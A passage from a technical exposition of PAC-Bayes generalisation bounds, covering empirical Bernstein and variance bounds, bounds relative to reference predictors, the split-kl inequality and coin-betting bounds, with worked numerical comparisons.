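Bandit algorithms need the inequality to hold for all sample sizes t up to n at once. Audibert proves this version by replacing x with n·ln(2/δ)/t², which makes the margin wider at small t than it would be for a sample size fixed in advance. A two-sided version needs ln(3/δ) because it can fail in three ways: the training loss can be too low or too high, or the sample variance can be too low.

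For M predictors, a union bound changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2M/δ). For infinite classes, Maurer and Pontil count the predictors one must tell apart on a sample of size 2n. The constants then grow from 2 to 18 and from 7/3 to 15. Change of measure can keep them small.

### A Bernstein bound for every posterior

The PAC-Bayes argument needs an exponential inequality for each predictor. For X ≤ 1 with mean zero and any λ > 0,

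E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 + λ²Ψ(λ)·E[X²], with Ψ(λ) = (exp(λ) − 1 − λ)/λ².

This follows because Ψ is an increasing function, so exp(u) ≤ 1 + u + Ψ(λ)u² whenever u ≤ λ. Applying it to X = L(h) − ℓ_i for each of the n examples, and then changing measure, gives for a λ fixed in advance

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + λΨ(λ)·V(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

Here V(ρ) is the posterior average of V(h), and λ multiplies the sum of the n deviations, not their mean. Audibert had used this bound in a 2004 PhD thesis.

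As before, the learner cannot know the best λ in advance. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, solve this with a grid. They require λ ≤ 1 for losses in [0,1], which allows them to replace Ψ(λ) by its value at 1, e − 2 ≈ 0.72. (As λ approaches zero, Ψ falls to ½, the constant in Bernstein's inequality.) With C for the KL divergence plus the logarithmic term, the best value is

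λ = √(C/((e − 2)·n·V(ρ))).

A useful λ cannot be arbitrarily small, because C is at least ln(1/δ) and the variance of a loss in [0,1] is at most ¼. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.025, every useful λ lies between 0.045 and 1. A geometric grid covers this interval by starting at 0.045 and multiplying repeatedly by a constant c₁ > 1. With c₁ = 1.15, the grid has 24 values. If the inequality at each value has failure probability δ/24, all 24 hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner can choose among them after seeing the data. This adds ln 24 ≈ 3.2 to the KL divergence in the bound. With a billion examples, the grid would have 65 values and the added term would be 4.2.

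The result is the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein bound. Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013), in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, state it for independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ₁, for all posteriors simultaneously,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + (1 + c₁)·√((e − 2)·V(ρ)·C₁/n), with C₁ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ν₁/δ₁),

as long as C₁ ≤ (e − 2)·n·V(ρ). When the variance is too small for that, the best λ would exceed 1. The learner then uses λ = 1, and the penalty is 2C₁/n. The number of grid values is

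ν₁ = ⌈ln(√((e − 2)n/(4·ln(1/δ₁))))/ln c₁⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

If the learner knew that the true variance in the running example was 0.01, this bound would give a penalty of 0.0137. Seldin and colleagues also observe that an upper bound can replace V(ρ), even if it depends on the sample. This is valid because the inequalities hold for all values of λ in the grid at once. The learner still needs an upper bound on V(ρ) that is valid for every posterior.

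### Bounding the variance for every posterior

Searching over predictors distorts the sample variance just as it distorts the training loss, so the bound on V(ρ) needs its own KL term. Tolstikhin and Seldin obtain it from the exponential form of the self-bounding property. For each predictor and every λ > 0,

E[exp(λn(V(h) − V̂(h)) − (λ²/2)·(n²/(n − 1))·V(h))] ≤ 1.

This resembles the condition for a canonical pair, with A = n(V(h) − V̂(h)) and B² = n²V(h)/(n − 1), but it covers only positive λ. Positive λ is enough because only an underestimate of the variance can harm the learner.

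The exponent is linear in V(h) and V̂(h), so change of measure turns both into posterior averages. With another geometric grid, this time with ratio c₂ and ν₂ values, the following holds for every λ on the grid and every posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ₂:

V(ρ) − V̂(ρ) ≤ λn·V(ρ)/(2(n − 1)) + C₂/(λn), with C₂ = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ν₂/δ₂).

The unknown V(ρ) appears on both sides. Choosing a good λ and solving for it gives

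V(ρ) ≤ V̂(ρ) + (1 + c₂)·√(V̂(ρ)·C₂/(2(n − 1))) + 2c₂C₂/(n − 1),

where

ν₂ = ⌈ln(½·√((n − 1)/ln(1/δ₂) + 1) + ½)/ln c₂⌉.

The exponential inequality holds for every positive λ, so in this step one could average it over the positive half of a normal distribution instead of a grid. The result is almost the same in the running example. Gaussian averaging does not suit the Bernstein step, where λ can be at most 1.

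### Putting the two bounds together

Tolstikhin and Seldin set δ₁ = δ₂ = δ/2. Both bounds then hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the smaller of ¼ and the upper bound on V(ρ) can replace V(ρ) in the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein bound. The resulting bound is fully empirical and holds for all posteriors.

In the running example, with c₁ = c₂ = 1.15 as in their experiments, both grids have 24 values. Each logarithmic term is ln(24/0.025) ≈ 6.87, so C₁ = C₂ ≈ 56.87. The upper bound on the variance is

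0.0100 + 0.0115 + 0.0131 ≈ 0.035,

about three and a half times the sample variance. The final penalty is

2.15·√(0.718 × 0.0345 × 56.87/10,000) ≈ 0.026.

The Gibbs risk is therefore at most 0.226 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 0.245 from the kl bound. The penalty falls from 0.045 to 0.026, and this time the learner can compute it.

The main term is still two and a half times the 0.0104 that Bernstein's inequality would give with a known variance of 0.01 and a freely chosen λ. Using e − 2 instead of ½ raises that figure by 20 per cent, using 1 + c₁ instead of 2 raises it by 7.5 per cent, and ln ν₁ raises it by 3 per cent, which brings it to 0.0137. The remaining factor of 1.86 comes from using 0.0345 in place of 0.01. Estimating the variance therefore increases the term more than all the other changes combined, whereas for one predictor it had little effect. The difference comes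 from the KL divergence, because the margin on the variance contains 56.87 where the single-predictor bound has 3.7.

The constants c₁ and c₂ trade a finer grid against a longer one. The logarithm makes long grids cheap:

| c₁ = c₂ | ν₁ | ν₂ | Upper bound on variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| 1.15 | 24 | 24 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| 1.02 | 158 | 166 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
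| 1.001 | 3,097 | 3,281 | 0.033 | 0.024 |

Much of the looseness in the first row comes from rounding in the proof. A λ that is off by a factor of two loosens the bound by 25 per cent, but the theorem's factor of (1 + c₁)/2 allows for 50 per cent.

### Where the closed form loses tightness

A learner with a computer does not need the closed form. The inequality for V(ρ) holds at every λ on the grid, and at the best λ it amounts to

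√V(ρ) ≤ √(C₂/(2(n − 1))) + √(V̂(ρ) + C₂/(2(n − 1))).

This gives an upper bound of 0.028 instead of 0.035. The learner can also evaluate the Bernstein step at each λ on its grid and use Ψ(λ) instead of e − 2. At the best value, λ ≈ 0.53, Ψ is about 0.60. Together the two changes reduce the penalty from 0.026 to 0.020 under the same assumptions and confidence.

The term 2c₂C₂/(n − 1) is the largest part of the variance bound in the running example, and it would keep the penalty at 0.016 even if the sample variance were zero. Tolstikhin and Seldin expect that a kl-type bound for the variance would shrink this term. The pairs in Seldin's exercise give such a bound. The squared difference (ℓ − ℓ′)² lies in [0,1] and has mean 2V(h), so the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound applies to it with n/2 pairs as the sample. If the paired estimate of the variance is also 0.01, inverting the kl bound numerically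 gives V(ρ) ≤ 0.025, without any grid. However, the paired estimate is noisier than V̂(ρ) and depends on how the learner forms the pairs.

### The same substitution in the self-normalised bounds

An upper bound on V(ρ) also completes the self-normalised bounds, which so far were only semi-empirical. With Delyon's weights, the posterior average of the variance proxy is, up to a factor of (n − 1)/n on V̂(ρ),

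w(ρ) = (1/3)·(V̂(ρ) + E_ρ[(L(h) − L̂(h))²]) + (2/3)·V(ρ).

The sample variance is known, and V(ρ) has an upper bound of 0.028. The squared gap between L(h) and L̂(h) is also unknown, but the proof of the kl bound, combined with Pinsker's inequality, limits its posterior average to (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n), or about 0.003.

Three inequalities now have to hold together, so each gets a failure probability of δ/3. The proxy is then at most 0.023, and Gaussian averaging with y = 1/n gives a penalty of 0.016. This is lower than the 0.020 from the Bernstein route because a third of the proxy uses the observed variance directly, with no safety margin. The same bound gave 0.0106 when the true variance was assumed to be 0.01, so having to estimate the variance increases the penalty by about half in the running example.

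### Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's version with squared losses

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári remove the unknown part of their bound in another way, by applying the bound twice. Let q(h) be the expected squared loss of a predictor, whose sample counterpart is the second moment q̂(h). Their semi-empirical bound replaces the Efron–Stein proxy with its upper limit,

V_ES(ρ) ≤ (q̂(ρ) + q(ρ))/n,

in which only q(ρ) is unknown. But q̂(h) is itself a function of the sample with mean q(h), so their theorem also limits the distance between the two. It requires an Efron–Stein proxy for q̂(h), and for losses in [0,1] this is easy to find. Since ℓ² − ℓ′² = (ℓ − ℓ′)(ℓ + ℓ′) and ℓ + ℓ′ ≤ 2,

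(ℓ² − ℓ′²)² ≤ 4(ℓ − ℓ′)².

The proxy for the squared losses is therefore at most four times the proxy for the losses. As in Tolstikhin and Seldin's proof, the unknown quantity appears on both sides of a solvable inequality, but this argument does not use self-bounding functions.

Their Theorem 5 states that for x ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−x),

|L(ρ) − L̂(ρ)| ≤ √(2(1/n² + 2U/n)·C), with C = KL(ρ‖π) + x + (x/2)·ln(1 + n)

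and U = q̂(ρ) + √(2q̂(ρ)C/n) + (2C + 2^(1/4)·√C + 1/√2)/n.

The printed proof contains two slips. It has 2 where the inequality above has 4, although losses of 1 and 0.9 already rule out the smaller constant: the left side is 0.036, while 2(ℓ − ℓ′)² is only 0.02. It also drops a factor of √C from a minor term. The corrected proof leads to

V_ES(ρ) ≤ β + 8C/n² + (√(8C)/n)·√β, with β = 2q̂(ρ)/n + √(2C)/n²,

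and the penalty is √(2(1/n² + V_ES(ρ))·C).

In the running example, q̂(ρ) is 0.05 if all predictors in the posterior have training losses near 0.20. The printed theorem then gives a penalty of 0.051. The corrected theorem gives 0.057, which is slightly worse than the McAllester-type bound's 0.054. The upper limit on the proxy is 0.233/n, only slightly below the worst-case 0.25/n, and C is 70.7 instead of 58.3. Part of the excess in C comes from the unnecessary factor x in front of the logarithm. Removing this factor lowers the corrected penalty to 0.050, which is still no better than the kl bound.

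Kuzborskij and Szepesvári describe the result as similar to Tolstikhin and Seldin's, except that it uses squared losses instead of the sample variance. Both penalties shrink at the same rate as n grows, but in the running example one is more than twice the other.

### When the missing centring matters

Variance and second moment differ by the square of the mean:

V̂(h) = q̂(h) − L̂(h)²,

up to the factor n/(n − 1) on the right. Using q̂(h) as the variance proxy therefore inflates it by a factor of 1 + L̂(h)²/V̂(h), which is large when a predictor's mean loss is large compared with the standard deviation of its losses.

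| Losses | Mean | Variance | Second moment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, with 1% errors | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Predictor A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Predictor B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Always ½ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | infinite |

For losses of 0 or 1 the ratio is 1/(1 − L̂(h)), so it stays below 2 for any predictor that is right on more than half the training examples. Centring also makes little absolute difference when the training loss is close to zero, because q̂(h) never exceeds L̂(h) and both proxies are then small. Centring matters more in regressions where the model misses by a similar amount on almost every example. If every loss is ½, the variance is zero but the second moment equals the worst-case proxy of ¼, so a bound based on squared losses gains nothing from the lack of variation.

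Theorem 5 does poorly in the running example partly because of centring, but also because the Efron–Stein proxy counts the spread twice and the corrected penalty includes a margin for estimating q(ρ). With q̂(ρ) = 0.01 instead of 0.05, that penalty would still be 0.040.

Averaging over the posterior adds a smaller effect. The average of L̂(h)² is at least L̂(ρ)², and it is larger if the training losses differ between predictors. These differences add to the penalty in a bound with q̂(ρ), but not in one with V̂(ρ), which measures each predictor's losses against that predictor's own mean.

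Subtracting a rough guess a of the mean from every loss can restore most of the centring. This leaves L(h) − L̂(h) unchanged but turns the second moment into V̂(h) + (L̂(h) − a)². The learner must choose a without looking at the data, and the exponential inequality must allow negative losses. The lemma of Mhammedi and colleagues allows them because it only requires an upper limit on the losses. In the running example, their bound with a well-chosen λ gives a penalty of 0.027 for the original losses. Subtracting a = 0.15 reduces the second moment from 0.05 to 0.0125 and the penalty to 0.015.

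## Measuring variance against a reference predictor

Under zero-one loss, a classifier with error rate L(h) has loss variance V(h) = L(h)(1 − L(h)), which is small only when the classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. At an error rate of 20 per cent it is 0.16, and the kl bound already takes this variance into account.

Two classifiers with high-variance losses can be easy to compare if they rarely disagree. Suppose both have an error rate of 20 per cent on a two-class problem, but they disagree on only 1 per cent of examples. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and since their error rates are equal, each is wrong in half of these cases. The difference between their losses is therefore 1 on 0.5 per cent of examples, −1 on another 0.5 per cent, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.01, a sixteenth of the variance of either loss.

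To use this, pick a reference predictor h₀ and write

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − L(h₀)] + L(h₀).

The bracket is the excess loss of the posterior relative to h₀. It needs a KL term because the learner chose ρ using the data, but its variance can be tiny. The last term has the full variance of 0.16 but needs no KL term, provided h₀ does not depend on the data used to test it. With n = 10,000, a KL divergence of 50 and known variances, Bernstein's inequality would give a penalty of about 0.013 for the bracket and 0.011 for the last term. The total of 0.024 is about half the 0.045 from the kl bound.

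### The un-expected Bernstein lemma

The variance of the difference is as unknown as any other. Mhammedi and colleagues avoid estimating it by using a version of Bernstein's lemma that contains only the observed square. If X ≤ b and 0 < η < 1/b, then

E[exp(η(E[X] − X) − η·c(η)·X²)] ≤ 1, with c(η) = (−ln(1 − ηb) − ηb)/(ηb²).

The lemma is called "un-expected" because X² is outside the expectation. The second-moment bound in the section on KL divergence comes from this lemma.

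The proof starts from an identity that holds for every u > −1:

(u − ln(1 + u))/u² = ∫₀¹ t/(1 + tu) dt.

The right-hand side decreases as u grows. Now put u = −ηX. Since X ≤ b, u is at least −ηb, so the left-hand side is at most its value at −ηb, which is c(η)/η. Rearranging gives

exp(−ηX − η·c(η)·X²) ≤ 1 − ηX.

Taking expectations turns the right-hand side into 1 − ηE[X], which is at most exp(−ηE[X]). Multiplying by exp(ηE[X]) then proves the lemma. Seldin credits the lemma to Fan, Grama and Liu (2015), whose work contains the inequality before expectations are taken. Mhammedi and colleagues proved that no smaller constant works for every X ≤ b. The critical case is a variable that equals b with very small probability and 0 otherwise.

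The Bercu–Touati lemma, which uses both X² and E[X²], holds for every real η and needs no upper limit on X. The un-expected lemma restricts η and needs an upper limit on X, but everything multiplying η can be computed. Its variance proxy is also smaller when ηb is small, because c(η) is then close to η/2 and the total weight on squares is about 1 instead of 2. The weight rises to 1.55 at η = 1/(2b) and grows without limit as η approaches 1/b.

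Even without the expected square, the limit on η protects against samples that miss the rare bad examples. A bound based on this lemma contains the term ln(1/δ)/(ηn), which always exceeds b·ln(1/δ)/n. If every loss in a sample of 100 is zero, the observed squares are also zero, but at δ = 0.05 this term is still about 0.03b or more.

X need not have mean zero, so X² measures its second moment, not its variance. Mhammedi and colleagues get a variance for a single predictor by applying the lemma to ℓ − L(h). The squares then average to the sample variance plus (L(h) − L̂(h))², and a separate inequality bounds the second term. This gives Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality with slightly worse constants. With change of measure, the same step gives a penalty of 0.016 in the running example, compared with 0.026 for Tolstikhin and Seldin's closed form.

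### References from the two halves of the sample

A learner rarely has a reference predictor from an outside source, so Mhammedi and colleagues train two. Let ĥ₁ be a predictor trained on the first half of the sample and ĥ₂ one trained on the second. Each serves as the reference on the half that it has not seen. For losses in [0,1], the bound has the form

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + [c(η)·V_n + (COMP_n + 2·ln(K/δ))/(ηn)] + [c(ν)·V′_n + 2·ln(K/δ)/(νn)].

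The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ simultaneously for all η and ν on the grid ½, ¼, …, 2^(−K), so the learner can choose both after seeing the data. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, K is 5. The other quantities are as follows.

- V_n is the average squared difference between the losses of a predictor drawn from ρ and those of the reference, with ĥ₂ as the reference on the first half and ĥ₁ on the second.
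- V′_n is the average squared loss of the references themselves. For losses of 0 or 1 this is simply their error rate on the half they have not seen.
- COMP_n is KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are priors learned from the two halves. With one prior π fixed in advance, it is 2·KL(ρ‖π).

(The published theorem has ln(K/δ) without the factor 2 in the second bracket. Its proof treats the tests of the two references as independent, but each reference's training data are the other's test data, so a single unlucky sample can spoil both tests.)

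V_n is small when the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that training on half the data gives nearly the same losses on the same examples as training on all of it. These losses don't have to be low, unlike in ordinary cross-validation, where only a low error helps. Regularisation makes V_n smaller because it keeps the half-sample predictors close to the final one.

The second bracket is of order √(V′_n/n) and does not involve the KL divergence. It remains because the learner must still estimate the references' true loss. If a classifier has a true error rate of 20 per cent, its training loss has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n, and comparing it with other classifiers does not reduce this. The bracket can shrink like 1/n only if the references make almost no mistakes.

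The table shows the penalties when all classifiers have a 20 per cent error rate and the posterior's classifiers disagree with the references on 1 per cent of examples. In the second row, both bounds use priors learned from the halves.

| Sample size | KL divergence from each prior | kl bound | Bound with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
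| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

In the first row, the doubled KL divergence and the extra term for testing the references cancel the whole gain. In the second, the KL divergence is so small that a reference can tighten the bound only slightly. Wu and Seldin (2022) give the same reason in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* for their finding that priors learned from data matter more than reference predictors. The reference helps most in the third row, where the KL divergence is large but still small compared with n.

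The general theorem also lets the reference change from example to example. In the second half, the reference for the jth example can be trained on all j − 1 earlier examples, so it approaches the predictor trained on the full sample. Mhammedi and colleagues expect this to tighten the bound substantially, but they did not try it because it requires training a new predictor for every example.

### The Bernstein condition

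Whether V_n shrinks as the sample grows depends on the learning problem. Let h* be the predictor with the lowest true loss in the class. The Bernstein condition with exponent β between 0 and 1 and constant B requires that, for every h,

E[(ℓ_h − ℓ_{h*})²] ≤ B·(L(h) − L(h*))^β,

where ℓ_h is the loss of h on a random example. A predictor that is nearly as good as the best must therefore have nearly the same losses on individual examples. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains why the condition concerns the difference and not the loss itself: the variance of the loss need not vanish even at h*.

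Random label noise gives a simple case with β = 1. Suppose noise flips each label in a two-class problem with probability 0.1, and h* predicts the original label. If h disagrees with h* on a share d of examples, then h is wrong on 90 per cent of these and h* on 10 per cent, so the excess loss of h is 0.8d. The squared difference between their losses is 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is d, and the condition holds with B = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Alquier cites a more general result by Mammen and Tsybakov, which only requires the probability of each label to stay at least a fixed distance τ from ½. The same calculation then gives B = 1/(2τ), which grows without limit as the label probabilities approach ½.

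*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) lists further cases with β = 1, including problems in which some predictor makes no mistakes and bounded losses with enough curvature. For bounded losses, β = 0 always works but is uninformative. No positive β works if another classifier has the same true loss as h* but errs on different examples, because its excess loss is zero while the mean squared difference between the two classifiers' losses is positive.

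The exponent determines how fast the first bracket can shrink. Suppose the posterior and both references have an excess loss of about r. Comparing each with h* shows that V_n is of order r^β, so the bracket is of order √(r^β·COMP_n/n). If r is itself about that size, solving for it gives

r ≈ (COMP_n/n)^(1/(2−β)).

This is the rate in Mhammedi and colleagues' theorem, up to constants, logarithms and a term of order COMP_n/n. If COMP_n/n = 0.01 and we ignore constants, the rate is 0.1 for β = 0, about 0.046 for β = ½, and 0.01 for β = 1. The theorem's bound also includes the excess losses of the posterior and the references, so it reaches this rate only if the learning algorithm keeps those losses small enough. In models with a fixed number of parameters, they are small enough for a Gibbs posterior with a suitable prior and for references that minimise the training loss.

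According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), Bartlett and Mendelson showed in 2006 that the Bernstein condition suffices for fast rates when the learner minimises training loss and the losses are bounded. For Gibbs posteriors, *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023) gives an excess risk of order d/n when the condition holds with β = 1, compared with √(d/n) in general, where d measures complexity. Those results describe how well a method will do, but their constants depend on the unknown distribution. To compute the bound with references, the learner measures V_n directly and doesn't need to know β or B. The bound holds even if the condition fails, although V_n may then stay large.

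### Shifting the losses in an older bound

Much of the gain comes from the reference rather than the new lemma, as Mhammedi and colleagues point out. One can apply Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound to the shifted losses ℓ_h − ℓ_{ĥ₁} on the second half and ℓ_h − ℓ_{ĥ₂} on the first, then apply it twice more to bound the losses of the references, with the posterior equal to the prior so that the KL term vanishes. Adding these bounds gives one of the same form, with a slightly smaller variance proxy than V_n because the sample variance subtracts the mean difference before squaring.

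The drawback of the shift is that the differences lie between −1 and 1, so the learner has to rescale them to [0,1] before applying the bound and double the result afterwards. Rescaling divides the variance by four but leaves the additive terms in the variance estimate unchanged, and these terms were already the largest part of the estimate in the running example. Mhammedi and colleagues derive a direct version with better constants, but their argument does not extend to references that change from example to example.

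### The split-kl inequality

For 0–1 losses, the difference between a classifier's loss and its reference's loss can only be −1, 0 or 1. Bernstein-type bounds use only the variance or second moment of this difference. The kl bound is almost as tight as possible for variables that take two values, but when the difference is usually 0, its mean is near the middle of the range, where the kl bound is loosest. Tolstikhin and Seldin, and later Mhammedi and colleagues, left open how to combine the strengths of both approaches.

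Wu and Seldin's answer is to split the difference into two variables with two values each. Let Z⁺ be 1 if the classifier is wrong and the reference right, and let Z⁻ be 1 if the reverse holds. The difference is Z⁺ − Z⁻. Write p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ for their averages over the sample and the posterior. For a reference h₀ that does not depend on the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

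L(ρ) − L(h₀) ≤ kl⁺(p̂⁺, ε) − kl⁻(p̂⁻, ε), with ε = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ))/n.

Here kl⁺(p̂, ε) and kl⁻(p̂, ε) are the largest and smallest p with kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ε. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes-kl bound twice, once for the upper bound and once for the lower bound, so the usual 2√n becomes 4√n.

Suppose the reference predictor is trained on separate data, so all 10,000 examples are available for the comparison, and the KL divergence is 50. If p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are both 0.005, then kl⁺ is 0.0169 and kl⁻ is 0.0006. The table compares the resulting penalty with those of other methods.

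| Method applied to the difference | Penalty |
|---|---|
| kl bound after rescaling to [0,1] | 0.108 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, closed form | 0.040 |
| Split-kl | 0.016 |
| Un-expected Bernstein | 0.015 |

These penalties cover only the excess loss, so the learner still has to bound L(h₀). Since h₀ is a single classifier, Wu and Seldin bound L(h₀) using the exact binomial distribution.

The two best methods, split-kl and un-expected Bernstein, are close here because positive and negative differences are equally common. Wu and Seldin simulated samples of 100 values, each −1, 0 or 1, for a single variable without a posterior. When nonzero values were equally likely to be positive or negative, the two bounds were nearly equal if most values were 0, and split-kl was tighter if few were. When 99 per cent of the nonzero values were positive and few values were 0, un-expected Bernstein did badly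 because it depends on the second moment, which was not small even though the variance was. When about 60 per cent of the values in that skewed case were 0, split-kl was the tightest bound. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound was the loosest in most settings.

The inequality also works for losses in an interval, with any fixed split point μ in place of 0. Predictor B from the first section has losses of 0, 0.2 and 1. If all predictors in the posterior had losses distributed like B's and the learner had chosen μ = 0.2 in advance, split-kl would give a penalty of 0.017 in the running example, without a reference predictor. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) uses this interval version for reinforcement learning.

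B is a favourable case because nearly all its losses equal μ exactly. When losses are spread over a continuum, each part of the split still takes many values, and the kl bound is loose for such variables. Seldin describes a finer split into K segments, based on a decomposition by Wu and colleagues. More segments capture more of the distribution's shape, but they add ln K to the KL term, and the result still depends on how much probability lies at the boundaries between segments.

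## Bounds from betting, which adapt to variance without estimating it

A bound based on betting uses the whole distribution of the losses, without splitting their range into segments. It also requires no reference predictor or upper limit on the true variance, because the variance enters the bound through the logarithm of a gambler's wealth.

### A game against a hypothesised mean

Take one predictor h with losses in [0,1], and suppose someone claims that its true loss is m. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this claim, one example at a time. Before each example the gambler picks a number λ, and a loss of ℓ then multiplies the wealth by

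1 + λ(ℓ − m).

The gambler chooses a positive λ to bet that the loss will be above m, or a negative λ to bet that it will be below. The gambler may not go into debt, so λ must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m.

If the claim is true, ℓ − m has mean zero and the factor has mean 1, so no strategy can raise the expected wealth. By Markov's inequality, the final wealth then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Large wealth is therefore evidence against m. Here are three rounds against the claim m = 0.5:

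| Round | Loss | Wealth with λ = −1 | Wealth with λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.95 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.54 | 5.12 |

A wealth of 2.54 is weak evidence, since it could occur with a probability of up to 39 per cent if m were correct. After eight more losses of 0.2, the cautious gambler would have more than 20, enough to reject m = 0.5 at δ = 0.05. The bold gambler would need only three such losses, but would be left with nothing after a single loss of 1.

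To bound L(h) from above, the learner plays this game for every m and rejects each m at which the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The largest m not rejected is the bound. In *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, Orabona and Jun (2021) trace the link between wealth and probability to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, and its explicit use for testing hypotheses to two papers from 1974.

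### Why wealth responds to variance

For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. With the same λ in every round, the logarithm of the wealth is therefore roughly

λ·Σ(ℓ_i − m) − (λ²/2)·Σ(ℓ_i − m)².

This is the exponent from the canonical condition, with the observed squares as the variance proxy. At a given distance between m and the training loss, the best λ gives a higher log-wealth when the losses vary less. Suppose 10,000 losses follow the distribution of predictor A or B from the first section, both with mean 0.20, and the claim is m = 0.22. The best constant bet reaches a log-wealth of about 108 on B's losses and about 12 on A's.

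Observed squares alone were unsafe for skewed losses. The exact factor 1 + λ(ℓ − m) avoids the problem because its mean is 1 for any distribution with mean m. In the earlier case, a predictor has a loss of 1 on one example in a hundred, and a sample of 100 contains only zeros. With λ = −100, the approximation would give a log-wealth of 50 against the true mean of 0.01. With the exact factor, λ cannot go below −1/0.99, so the wealth is at most 2.73. Such a sample has probability 0.366, and 0.366 × 2.73 = 1, as a fair game requires.

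The best log-wealth divided by n equals the smallest KL divergence from the observed distribution of losses to any distribution on [0,1] with mean m, as Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*. The best log-wealth therefore depends on the whole observed distribution, not just on its mean and variance.

### The price of hindsight

The best constant λ depends on losses the gambler has not yet seen. Regret is the log-wealth this λ would have earned minus the log-wealth the gambler achieves. To keep regret small, the gambler can spread the initial wealth over all permitted values of λ and let each share grow or shrink on its own. Thomas Cover introduced this strategy for investors as the universal portfolio. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) compares it to buying and holding a set of constant strategies.

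The investment view also makes the regret easy to bound. Each factor can be written as

1 + λ(ℓ − m) = b·(ℓ/m) + (1 − b)·(1 − ℓ)/(1 − m),

where b runs from 0 to 1 as λ runs over its range. The gambler thus holds a share b in an asset that pays ℓ/m and the rest in one that pays (1 − ℓ)/(1 − m). Multiplying out n such factors gives a sum of terms b^k(1 − b)^(n−k) with nonnegative coefficients. The best constant b can therefore beat the mixture by at most the largest ratio, over all k, between the maximum of b^k(1 − b)^(n−k) and its average over the mixture.

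If the mixture has density proportional to 1/√(b(1 − b)), this ratio is largest at k = 0 and k = n. The regret is then at most

r_n = ln(√π·Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + ½)) ≈ ½·ln(πn),

where π is the number 3.14…, not the prior, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. At n = 10,000 this is 5.18.

### The coin-betting theorem

Let G_n(h,m) be the log-wealth of the best constant bet against m on the losses of h. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all posteriors simultaneously,

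E_ρ[G_n(h,L(h))] ≤ C_n, with C_n = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + r_n.

The proof imagines one mixture gambler for each predictor, who bets against the true loss L(h). Nobody has to know L(h), because these gamblers exist only in the proof. Let W_n(h) be their wealth after n examples. Change of measure with f = ln W_n(h) gives

E_ρ[ln W_n(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[W_n(h)].

Each W_n(h) is the wealth from a fair game and the prior is fixed, so E_π[W_n(h)] is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 1/δ at all sample sizes with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding the regret replaces the gamblers' log-wealth with that of the best constant bet, which completes the proof.

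The maximum over λ is inside the posterior average, so each predictor gets its own best λ, whereas Gaussian averaging led to a bound with one λ for the whole posterior. In the running example, C_n = 50 + 3.00 + 5.18 = 58.17, slightly less than the 58.3 in the kl bound, even though the theorem covers all sample sizes.

### Two relaxations from one event

The theorem is hard to read because L(h) appears inside a maximum. Replacing the logarithm by simpler lower bounds turns it into familiar inequalities.

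For the first, use the fact that the logarithm is concave. Its value at a loss between 0 and 1 is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two ends:

ln(1 + λ(ℓ − m)) ≥ ℓ·ln(1 + λ(1 − m)) + (1 − ℓ)·ln(1 − λm).

Sum over the sample and set λ = (L̂(h) − m)/(m(1 − m)). The two logarithms become ln(L̂(h)/m) and ln((1 − L̂(h))/(1 − m)), so

G_n(h,m) ≥ n·kl(L̂(h)‖m).

Because kl is convex, we can move the posterior average inside it, which gives kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ C_n/n. This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with ln(2√n) replaced by r_n, which is never larger. The concavity step is exact when every loss is 0 or 1, but otherwise it discards some of the gambler's gains.

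The second relaxation keeps the squares. For |x| ≤ 1 and |λ| < 1,

ln(1 + λx) ≥ λx + (ln(1 − |λ|) + |λ|)·x².

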